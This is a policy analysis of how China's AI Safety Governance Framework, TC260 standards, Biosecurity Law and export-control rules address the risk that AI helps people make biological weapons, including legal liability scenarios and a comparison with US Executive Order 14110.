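# Biological weapons risk in China's AI Safety Governance Framework and AI standards

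## The Chinese bodies and documents involved, and what AI uplift means

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese document that describes the dangers of artificial intelligence and recommends measures against them. A standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), published the first version in September 2024 and has released a new one every September since, the latest on 14 September 2026. The first version already included the risk that AI could help people without expert training make biological weapons. The Framework is not a law, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. It matters because Chinese regulators and standards bodies build on documents of this kind, sometimes within months.

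### Who writes the documents

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guides the drafting of the framework, and TC260 publishes it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting of the 2025 version. None of the three bodies works mainly on biology or arms control.

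Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) describes TC260 as a committee formed by the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the agency in charge of national standards. Sheehan and Singer place both TC260 and CNCERT/CC under the CAC. The two accounts are compatible because TC260 formally belongs to the standards system but works under the CAC's guidance on AI. For national standards, TC260 proposes and administers the draft, but the title page lists SAC and its parent ministry, the State Administration for Market Regulation, as the authors.

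The bodies credited with preparing the framework have changed between versions. For Framework 2.0 (September 2025), CNCERT/CC brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies, according to the CAC's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. For Framework 3.0 (September 2026), the notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists TC260 itself as the organiser. It names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC, but not CNCERT/CC.

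English-language press reports are often imprecise about who issued a Chinese document. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says "the Chinese government" issued version 3.0, but the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) carries only the committee's name. This matters because a text's legal force in China depends heavily on who issues it.

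### Where the Framework ranks

The table lists the kinds of document from strongest to weakest. Departmental rules have their own row because China's main generative AI rules are departmental rules.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the central government's cabinet | Binding, but may not contradict a law | Regulations on network data security |
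| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, including the CAC | Binding, below laws and administrative regulations | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding technical requirements | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary unless a law or regulator relies on it | Specifications for generative AI training data (2025) |
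| TC260 technical document | TC260 | Guidance | The AI Safety Governance Framework |

China's national standards are either mandatory or recommended. Article 2 of the Standardization Law, in AppInChina's translation, requires firms to implement mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages adoption" of recommended ones. A mandatory standard on AI labelling took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a vendor's guide. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has begun drafting another mandatory standard, on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps.

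The CAC's notice of 2025 describes Framework 2.0 as a technical document of the committee, which puts it in the bottom row. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety*, calls such documents "quasi-standards": they give industry something to work from while no national standard exists, and they often serve as raw material for one. (SAC has a separate series of "guidance technical documents", whose numbers begin with GB/Z. Despite the similar name, these come from SAC and not from the committee.)

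"Non-binding" therefore means that no authority can punish a company merely for departing from the Framework. The text can still have an effect, because passages from it can move into documents higher up the table. TC260 released a technical document on the security of generative AI services, TC260-003, in March 2024, and by May it had published a draft national standard with most of the same content but milder requirements. TC260-003 allowed providers to build only on foundation models registered with the authorities, and the draft dropped that condition. Under TC260-003, providers were to suspend a user after three illegal or harmful inputs in a row, or five in a day; the draft left the number open. A sentence about biological weapons in the Framework could well reappear in a standard, though perhaps in a weaker form.

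Framework 2.0 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST are both voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer argue that China is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the US. Their evidence is mostly about timing. TC260 had a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the first Framework within four months of its release, and ten days after releasing Framework 2.0 it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks. This is good evidence that the Framework sets the agenda for standards work, but weaker evidence about the passage on weapons, because the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer point to concern the labelling of AI-generated content.

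A regulator can also assess companies against a voluntary text without changing the text's status. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is not compulsory, but supervisors can use it this way. TC260 seems to intend the same for its guidance generally. In the official summary of its ethics guidelines for AI applications, TC260 (2026) offered them as a reference for regulatory authorities, as well as for developers and users.

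China Briefing, published by a consultancy that sells compliance advice, goes further for GB/T standards. It says regulators frequently use these voluntary standards to judge compliance with binding laws, and state-owned firms may require them in tenders before they become compulsory. The penalties then come from the underlying law. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, they can reach 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) or five percent of the previous year's turnover. The consultancy has some interest in stressing such risks, and GB/T standards rank above the Framework, but China Briefing describes the same mechanism as Wen does.

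Readers of English summaries have reason to distrust strong verbs. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, writes that an addendum to Framework 2.0 "mandates" ultimate human control over AI, but a technical document can only recommend such control.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-language writers on AI tend to use "safety" for harm that a system causes, and "security" for protection against attackers or for the interests of a state. Translators of Chinese titles therefore have to choose between the two words, and they do not all choose the same one.

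The Framework came out under two English names in the same week. TC260's official English version has "AI Safety Governance Framework" on the cover, while Xinhua's English service reported a "security governance framework". Georgetown University's translation of a national standard from SAMR and SAC renders *anquan* both ways in a single title, which begins "Cybersecurity Technology" and continues *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. Geopolitechs translates the second part as "Security Specifications", so someone searching in English could easily take the two translations for separate standards.

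Readers can judge how much weight TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) gives to weapons only from its wording and proposed measures, not from the word "safety" in its title. In much Western writing, "AI safety" suggests concern with catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or systems that escape human control. The Framework covers both, but its "safety risks" also include leaked business secrets, intellectual property breaches, and foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0 and note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far.

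The same word, *anquan*, is part of *shengwu anquan* (生物安全), the usual Chinese term for biosecurity, which also covers biosafety. English-speaking specialists often separate the two, using "biosafety" for accidents and "biosecurity" for theft and deliberate misuse.

### Two ways of grouping weapons

Western policy on advanced AI usually groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The Framework groups nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with missiles, and does not name radiological weapons.

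The list probably includes missiles, which can also carry ordinary explosives, because it comes from arms control. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and "their means of delivery". TC260 also placed its 2024 passage under the heading of dual-use items and technologies, an export-control term for those with both civilian and weapons uses. The omission of radiological weapons is not unique to China. The Congressional Research Service also uses "weapons of mass destruction" to mean only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

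Western summaries tend to substitute one grouping for the other. Sheehan and Singer discuss "CBRN" misuse in Framework 2.0 while quoting a passage on "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Biological weapons are on both lists, so the substitution doesn't affect them. But the difference would matter to a developer who wanted to satisfy both sets of documents, because a test programme built around CBRN might not include any questions about missiles.

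### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine or a library. A model that only repeats textbook information may therefore give alarming answers but provide almost no uplift.

Suppose 200 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt the same planning task, and independent experts mark the results. Half, chosen at random, may use only the internet, while the other half may also use an AI model. In the first group 10 of 100 succeed, and in the second 25 of 100. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a success rate two and a half times as high.

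Small changes to this invented experiment can change the measured uplift considerably. If the first group had no internet access and only 2 people in it succeeded, the same model would appear to give 23 points of uplift. If the volunteers were trained biologists, 80 might succeed without the model and 82 with it, an uplift of 2 points. Uplift therefore depends on the task, the people and the alternatives available to them, as well as on the model. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point uplift is roughly 10 points either way. With 20 in each group and the same success rates, it would be about 23 points, so the result would be consistent with the model making no difference.

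A weapon also takes more than one task. The 2024 Framework refers to designing, synthesising, acquiring and using weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 50 percent chance of success at each of four independent stages, and so about a 6 percent chance of completing all four. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 90 percent raises the overall chance to 11 percent, and one that does so at all four raises it to 66 percent. But if one stage stays at 5 percent, perhaps because it depends on manual skill that a written answer cannot convey, the overall chance is less than 4 percent even with 90 percent at each of the others. So a high score on a test of biological knowledge does not show how much a model would help someone in practice.

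In 2024, TC260 was concerned that AI might be "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts". This describes uplift, but TC260 gave no baseline or figure for it.

Uplift also depends on the kind of AI system. A chatbot runs on a language model trained mostly on text, and can explain a concept, summarise papers or suggest why an experiment failed in ordinary language. Because anyone can use it, the main worry is that it brings a beginner closer to the level of a trained person. A biological design tool is a specialised model trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and it produces predictions or designs. AlphaFold, a well-known specialised biological model, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. To get much from such tools, a user generally has to know what to ask for and how to judge the result, and still needs a laboratory to make and test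 anything. The worry is therefore mainly that they extend what experts can do. This distinction is less clear for AI agents, because a language model that can operate a design tool may supply some of the expertise the user lacks.

*Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan et al., 2025) includes a chapter by the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos that calls for a nuanced, evidence-based understanding of how AI could assist biological attacks. The Framework's weapons passages lack that nuance. The 2024 version's reference to non-experts fits chatbots best, and so does the 2025 text that Jiang quotes, which concerns knowledge in training data and systems that look up outside documents. The word "design" appears in both versions and could cover chatbots or other AI systems.

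## China's biosecurity law and where AI fits in it

China's rules against biological weapons are much older than its rules on AI. They began with an arms control treaty, expanded to include export controls, and since April 2021 have included a general Biosecurity Law. That law bans helping anyone "in any way" to acquire a biological weapon, which is broad enough to cover help from a chatbot. But it sets no specific penalty for breaking the ban and gives AI developers no particular duty to prevent such help.

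### From treaties to export licences

China belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members commit not to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons. The treaties bind governments, so each government needs its own laws to bind companies and individuals. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on National Implementation Measures* (2003) lists the Customs Law, the Criminal Law and dedicated export rules among the laws behind China's biological export controls. A longer ministry list of non-proliferation laws includes statutes on veterinary medicines (1987), infectious diseases (1989) and animal and plant quarantine (1991). For a long time, then, China relied on a patchwork of laws, many of which had ordinary health or farming purposes.

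In 2002, China's State Council issued dedicated export rules, the *Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Biological Agents and Related Equipment*, which barred anyone from exporting a listed agent, device or technology without a licence. The foreign recipient had to guarantee that it would not use the goods for biological weapons, and that it would not change their declared use or pass them on without the Chinese government's consent. The State Council chose the listed items mainly for their dual-use character and the risk they would pose if used for non-peaceful purposes, so the list includes pathogens never found in China. The Chinese government also issued similarly structured measures on chemical exports. Exporters who broke either set of rules could lose their licence to trade abroad, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Chem-Bio Export Control Laws*.

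These rules already covered knowledge as well as goods. "Export" included exchanges, gifts, exhibitions, assistance, services and other forms of technology transfer. A Chinese laboratory could therefore need a licence just to explain a listed technology to a foreign partner.

The legislature passed the Export Control Law and the Biosecurity Law on the same day, 17 October 2020, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) took effect on 1 December 2024 and replaced the separate rules on nuclear, missile, biological and chemical exports. The Framework groups the same four kinds of weapon together.

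The 2024 regulation is broader than the old biological rules in ways that could matter for AI. It defines dual-use items as goods, technologies and services, "including relevant technical reference and other data", particularly those usable for weapons of mass destruction. A transfer counts as an export if the item leaves mainland China, or if a Chinese person or organisation provides it to a foreigner. With the State Council's approval, the commerce ministry can also put temporary controls on unlisted items. These last up to two years and can be extended twice, so the ministry could control an item for six years before it had to add it to the list or lift the controls. Under a rule the State Council carried over from the Export Control Law, exporters also need a licence for unlisted items if they know, or should know, that the items may be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism.

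### What the Biosecurity Law covers

Covington's *China Enacts Biosecurity Law* (2020) traces the law to a 2019 proposal that the Covid-19 pandemic sped up. NPC Observer names the legislature's environmental protection committee as the main drafter. These origins help explain why the law is so broad and why weapons are only a small part of it.

The opening articles of China's biosecurity law (NPC Standing Committee, *Order of the President of the People's Republic of China*, 2020) apply it to epidemics, biotechnology, pathogen laboratories, human genetic resources, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes, bioterrorism and biological weapons, and "other biosecurity-related activities". Article 8 bars any organisation or individual from endangering biosecurity and gives everyone the right to report those who do.

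A national mechanism coordinates biosecurity work. Its members under Article 11 are the departments of health, agriculture, science and technology, and foreign affairs, along with military bodies. The CAC, the regulator behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, is not among the named members, but it could still take part in biosecurity work as a "relevant department", a phrase that appears throughout the law.

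The NPC Standing Committee's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) sorts biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk, according to the possible harm to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Under Article 38, only legal persons established in China, not individuals, may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must first get approval or file a record. They must also assess the risks and prepare an emergency plan. The law lets ministries decide which projects belong in each tier.

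Pathogen experiments must take place in a laboratory with the right level of protection. Work on highly pathogenic microbes needs approval from a health or agriculture authority at provincial level or above. The laboratory director must approve everyone who enters a high-level laboratory, and the police supervise its security. Individuals may not set up a pathogen laboratory or carry out pathogen experiments.

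Most of the law is about physical things, but its chapter on human genetic resources also covers information. Anyone who gives foreign organisations access to information on Chinese human genetic resources must first report to the authorities and hand over a copy of the information. A company that shared such data abroad to train a biological model would fall under this rule. But the rule is mainly meant to keep control of a national resource, and it would do little to stop someone from training a model on public data about pathogens.

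The NPC Standing Committee's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) has only five articles on bioterrorism and biological weapons, one of which concerns weapons left in China by past wars. Article 61, the main ban, forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire, store, possess or use biological weapons, or to instigate, finance or assist others to develop or acquire them. Article 62 requires ministries to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for bioterrorism or weapons production, and to supervise the listed items.

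In Article 85, the NPC Standing Committee defined biological weapons largely by purpose. An agent or toxin counts as a weapon if its type and quantity are not needed for prevention, protection or other peaceful ends. A vial that is lawful in a vaccine institute could therefore be a weapon elsewhere. The definition of bioterrorism is narrower, because it requires the intentional use of pathogens or toxins to cause social panic for a political purpose. Someone who planned to poison a former employer out of spite would fall outside that definition, but the weapons ban would still apply.

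The table lists the main duties, who bears them and the penalties in the law itself. The amounts come from the official English translation of the 2020 text.

| Subject | Main duty | Who bears it | Penalty in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology research | Avoid prohibited work; identify the risk tier; obtain approval or file a record for the upper two tiers | The organisation doing the research, and its responsible staff for prohibited work | 1–10 million yuan for prohibited work, or 10–20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million; 20,000–200,000 yuan for breaking safety rules |
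| Listed equipment and biological agents | Register purchases and imports; individuals may not buy or hold them | Buyers, importers and holders | Up to 1 million yuan |
| Pathogen laboratories | Use the right level of laboratory; control entry; report leaks and thefts | The host institution, its legal representative and the laboratory director | Orders to stop and warnings; dismissal after serious consequences |
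| Human genetic resources | Obtain approval for collection and for joint research with foreigners | Organisations that collect or use them; foreign organisations may not collect them in China | 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or more where the gains are large; up to 10 million for foreign organisations, or more on the same basis |
| Biological weapons | Do not make, acquire, hold or use them, or help others to make or acquire them | Everyone | No specific penalty |
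| Control lists, monitoring and emergency response | Draw up lists, watch trade, deal with attacks | Ministries, military bodies and provincial governments | Disciplinary sanctions for officials who neglect their duties |

The biosecurity law sets no penalty specifically for weapons because it relies on other laws to punish them. Under Article 82, violations that amount to crimes go to the criminal courts, and under Article 83, other relevant laws and regulations apply where the biosecurity law sets no penalty. Authorities might also treat weapons work as "prohibited" biotechnology research, which carries the law's heaviest fines (10 million yuan is about US$1.5 million) and a possible lifetime ban from the field. The armed forces follow separate rules from the Central Military Commission.

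### Ethics rules and orders for synthetic DNA

Some Chinese rules on biological research rely more on professional judgement than on police or licences. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, for example, are voluntary principles that universities and scientific bodies can use to write codes of conduct for scientists. Under these principles, researchers should consider how their work could be misused, but the principles create no legal duty for software companies.

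China's 2023 science ethics review measures address AI more directly. They require institutions in the life sciences, medicine and AI to set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas, which puts biology and AI under one review system. The committee reviews the institution's own research. It could ask whether a planned biological model invites misuse, but it would have no role when a member of the public later typed a dangerous question into a finished product.

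Screening DNA orders may be a more direct barrier. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check the sequence a customer wants and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. A user who follows a chatbot's advice may still have to buy material from one of these companies, which can refuse the order.

China does not appear to have a binding rule requiring such checks. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *基因合成筛查的机制及应用*, argue that China needs to build its own screening system as soon as possible. They work at Tianjin University, one of the country's main centres for biosecurity policy, and would be unlikely to argue this if a national system were already running. They envisage a platform that uses AI to connect regulators, DNA suppliers, equipment makers and customers, and to monitor risky orders in real time. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic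 Acid Synthesis Screening*, name the United States, the European Union, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as places where order screening has become central to biosecurity policy. Their list is not meant to be complete, but China's absence from it is consistent with the Tianjin paper.

The Biosecurity Law may already offer a basis for a screening rule. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that a few of the law's sections could plausibly be read as calling for screening. The best candidate is probably Article 39, which requires buyers to register listed equipment and "special biological factors". Ministries could try to list certain DNA sequences under it. But the law defines biological factors as animals, plants, microbes, toxins and other bioactive substances, and it is debatable whether a short, inert piece of DNA qualifies.

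China's DNA synthesis industry is large enough for the gap to matter outside the country. *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025) puts the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan in the 2023 financial year, about 13 percent of the 7.16 billion yuan world market.

### Whether biosecurity law mentions AI

The Biosecurity Law's chapters on risk control, biotechnology, laboratories, genetic resources, weapons and penalties do not mention artificial intelligence. The NPC Standing Committee amended the law on 26 April 2024, and the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) keeps ten chapters on the same subjects, none of them about AI.

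A further revision does not seem close. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, schedules 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading. The Biosecurity Law is not among them, nor is it on the list of projects in preparation. Its absence is good evidence about priorities, but the plan leaves room to add bills on national security, so a revision could still be added late.

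The preparatory list includes legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, with instructions to continue research and drafting. Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* reports that the vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law in 2026, and MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) describes a similar commitment by the cabinet. If China creates a legal duty concerning AI and biological weapons, it is at least as likely to put it in a general AI law as in the Biosecurity Law.

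Some Chinese legal scholars already count the Biosecurity Law as part of AI governance. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection published at Tsinghua University, covers the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In one chapter, Li Qiang, who heads a military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, explains that China has no single AI statute and relies on existing laws to control this misuse. He lists the Biosecurity Law among them, along with the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

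Li is probably right that the Biosecurity Law applies to a terrorist who happens to use AI. He is less convincing when he cites it among the laws that guard against AI misuse by requiring incident reporting, because its reporting duties fall on bodies such as medical institutions and pathogen laboratories, not on chatbot providers. The legislature did add AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but the part Li quotes is a general call for better AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, with no specific link to biology.

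### A test case: a chatbot that helps with a weapon

Suppose a company offers a chatbot to the public in China. A user asks it for help with a biological weapon, and it gives an answer that would be of real help. The company did not intend this and does not notice it at the time. No known Chinese case has dealt with this situation, so the analysis that follows is an interpretation of the texts.

The user is easier to hold liable. Article 61 does not list asking a question among its banned acts, though a prosecutor might argue that gathering instructions is an early part of developing a weapon. The law is much clearer about physical acts. A private individual cannot lawfully buy a listed agent, hold listed equipment or experiment with pathogens, and each act can bring a fine of up to one million yuan even without proof of a weapons purpose.

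Article 125 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime to illegally make, trade, transport or store infectious pathogens in a way that endangers public safety. Article 120-2 makes it a crime to prepare for terrorism, which includes planning it. A user who consulted a chatbot while planning a terrorist attack could therefore commit a crime before obtaining any material, and the chat log would be evidence of it. AI makes little difference here, since the same articles would apply to someone who had used a textbook.

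The company's liability depends almost entirely on what "assist" means. Article 61 does not say that the helper must know about the weapon, and "in any way" favours a broad reading, under which the company assisted the user by providing the chatbot's answer. But "assist" appears alongside "instigate" and "finance", which usually describe deliberate conduct, and this supports a narrower reading that covers only deliberate help. The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, because the ban has no penalty of its own and the case would have to go through other laws. Article 25 of the Criminal Law requires accomplices to share in an intentional crime, so a company that did not know what the user was doing would be hard to convict as an accomplice.

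If staff saw the conversations, understood them and kept the account open, the company would look much more like a helper. In serious cases, Article 287-2 of the Criminal Law punishes those who knowingly give technical support to people committing crimes online. Article 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Law also requires internet providers to stop the spread of terrorist content, keep records and report to the police. But a provider could easily miss a technical answer about a microbe, because it may contain nothing that looks like terrorism.

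The other duties in the Biosecurity Law are hard to apply to a chatbot company. Article 35 makes organisations responsible for the safety of their own biotechnology research, development and application, which the law defines as activities that study, alter, synthesise or use living things through science and engineering. Running a general chatbot does not naturally fit that definition. A company that builds a biological design tool and tests the results in its own laboratory clearly fits it, but the position of a company that only sells the software is less clear. Inspectors may enter premises, copy records and seize equipment linked to a suspected violation, so they could probably investigate a chatbot company even if they could not fine it.

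AI regulation gives the authorities more control over AI providers. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures on generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the regulator. If it discovers a user engaged in illegal activity, it must act against the account and report that too. These duties apply whatever the subject, so they cover biological weapons without mentioning them. But they begin only when the provider discovers the problem, and they do not require anyone to measure a model's biological abilities before release.

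The result may be different if the user is foreign, because under the 2024 export regulation a Chinese company that provides controlled technical data to a foreign individual is exporting it, even if that person is in Shanghai. If the chatbot's answer contained technology on the control list, the company could be guilty of exporting without a licence, an offence that does not depend on Article 61's wording about assistance. The company might therefore face a clearer legal risk for answering a foreign student than for giving a Chinese student the same answer. It would have a reasonable defence if the information was already public. The licensing system is also awkward to apply to millions of short conversations, because regulators designed it for contracts with named end users.

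The export question is more pressing for open-weight models, because publishing a model's parameters makes it available to every foreigner with an internet connection. The company also cannot see what users ask a published model, so a duty to act on what it discovers has little practical effect. The commerce ministry could in principle place a highly capable biological model under temporary control as a dual-use technology without the legislature amending any law. It would first have to decide which models were dangerous enough, and neither the export regulation nor the Biosecurity Law sets a capability threshold.

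## The first mentions of biological weapons in Chinese AI documents, and the 2024 Framework

The first official Chinese guidance on AI to mention biological weapons seems to be TC260-003, TC260's technical document on generative AI services, dated 29 February 2024. It mentions them in one sentence. Framework 1.0, which TC260 released on 9 September 2024, describes the danger more fully and includes several measures against it. Its description is very close to the wording of a 2023 US executive order. Neither Chinese document requires a company to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

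### The general rules of 2023

In July 2023, the CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI services. The measures' rules on illegal content cover biological weapons only indirectly, but Article 17 also provides for a security assessment. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes a later document, TC260-003, as setting the standard for that assessment. This role gives TC260-003 much of its practical importance.

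In October 2023, President Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which sets out China's position on how countries should govern AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) highlights the Initiative's call to prevent risks and to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. These aims could cover almost any danger, and they include no specific steps for developers to take about weapons. TC260 later presented Framework 1.0 as a way to carry out the Initiative.

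China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the United States, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the declaration as acknowledging potential catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. By the end of 2023, the Chinese government had therefore accepted in an international text that misuse of AI could be catastrophic, but its domestic guidance did not yet include this risk.

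### One sentence in TC260-003

The sentence is in Chapter 4, on general provisions. In Georgetown University's translation of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. They are to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on security risks such as the use of generative AI to write malware or "create biological or chemical weapons". TC260 released a draft for comment in October 2023, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, so the sentence may be a few months older than the final text.

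The sentence is formally a requirement. The Chinese original of TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) uses the verb *ying* (应, "shall"). TC260 reserves *yi* (宜, "should") for recommendations, which don't affect the overall result of an assessment. But the sentence only requires providers to pay attention, and it is hard to show that a company has failed to do that.

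The assessment rules weaken the sentence further. When a provider files its service with the authorities, TC260 expects it to assess itself, or hire someone to do so, and submit a report. The assessment must give a separate finding and evidence for every provision in Chapters 5 to 8, but the weapons sentence is in Chapter 4. A company can therefore submit a complete report, signed by its legal representative and the responsible managers, without mentioning biological weapons.

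Chapters 5 to 8 refer instead to a list of 31 risks in an appendix. The table shows how TC260 grouped them and how many test questions it recommended for each.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Recommended minimum of test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
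| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable content in medical or other critical services | 20 |

None of the 31 is about weapons. A few could cover them if read broadly, such as endangering national security, harming another person's health, or the catch-all "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". A careful company could write questions about pathogens and put them under the catch-all, but TC260 did not instruct it to. "Promotion of terrorism" is a poor fit for a technical answer that doesn't promote anything.

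A company could add questions on biological weapons, fail all of them, and still pass. The recommended test bank has at least 2,000 questions, and the minimums in the table account for 1,130 of them. Suppose a company includes 50 questions on biological weapons, and its model gives a dangerous answer to every one of them and a bad answer to 3 percent of the rest. A random draw of 1,000 questions would include about 25 on weapons, and the model would fail about 54 questions in total. Its pass rate would be close to 95 percent, above the 90 percent TC260 requires. An answer also fails only if it contains one of the 31 risks, so an assessor would first have to decide that the weapons answers fell under one of those risks.

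A separate test uses a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The bank has to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups, which concern political and similar content, and discrimination. Elsewhere, TC260 wanted models to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others normally. A worrying question about microbes may look like homework to a non-specialist, and on a plain reading of this rule the model should answer it.

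The list of contributors may help explain the imbalance. TC260 credits the drafting to standards and cybersecurity bodies, universities, a police research institute, and companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI. None of them works mainly on biology or arms control. They knew a great deal about filtering online content, and the 31 risks largely extend that work. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) has since made the document a national standard.

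### What Framework 1.0 says about weapons

TC260 divided the risks in Framework 1.0 into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Weapons appear in the second category, under "real-world risks", in section 3.2.2(c) on the misuse of dual-use items and technologies. The section before it covers crime, including terrorism, gambling and drugs.

According to section 3.2.2(c), "improper use or abuse" of AI poses a danger to national security, economic security and public health security. The section gives two examples. In the first, AI greatly reduces the skills non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In the second, AI designs cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws.

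The mention of public health security suits biological weapons better than anything else on the list, because an infectious agent can spread far beyond its target. Whoever first chose the verb "synthesise" was probably thinking of chemistry and biology, since the word doesn't describe making a missile. The four verbs also cover more than the February sentence, which mentioned only making weapons. Under the Framework, help with buying a restricted material or releasing a finished agent would count as a risk.

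The 2024 passage refers only to non-experts, so it also leaves out trained biologists who use AI to do something that was previously beyond any individual. It does not identify who the non-experts might be, whereas the 2025 revision names extremists and terrorists, as China Daily reported. Although public health is one of the interests at stake, the Framework gives health authorities no specific role in protecting it.

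### The likeness to Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, a little over ten months before TC260 released the Framework. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose AI model that performs very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. It gave three examples of such tasks, and the first two closely resemble the two examples in the Framework.

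| Element | Executive Order 14110 | Framework 1.0, official English text |
|---|---|---|
| Interests at stake | "security, national economic security, national public health or safety" | "national security, economic security, and public health security" |
| Effect on the user | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" |
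| Stages | "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles |
| Cyber method | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |
| Cyber targets | "a wide range of potential targets" | "a wide range of potential targets" |

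Any one of these matches could be chance. Two drafters thinking about how a person gets a weapon might well choose similar verbs. They are much less likely to choose the same four in the same order, apply them to "non-experts", put the same three interests in front, and follow with a cyber example that has the same method and targets. The list of interests also repeats, almost word for word, the definition of critical infrastructure in a 2001 US statute.

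One objection is that the comparison uses TC260's own English version. A translator who knew the order might have borrowed its phrases, which would make the English version closer to the order than the Chinese original is. This could explain individual phrases, such as "a wide range of potential targets". It explains the similar structure less well, because a translator would normally keep the author's sequence of ideas and would not add stages or examples.

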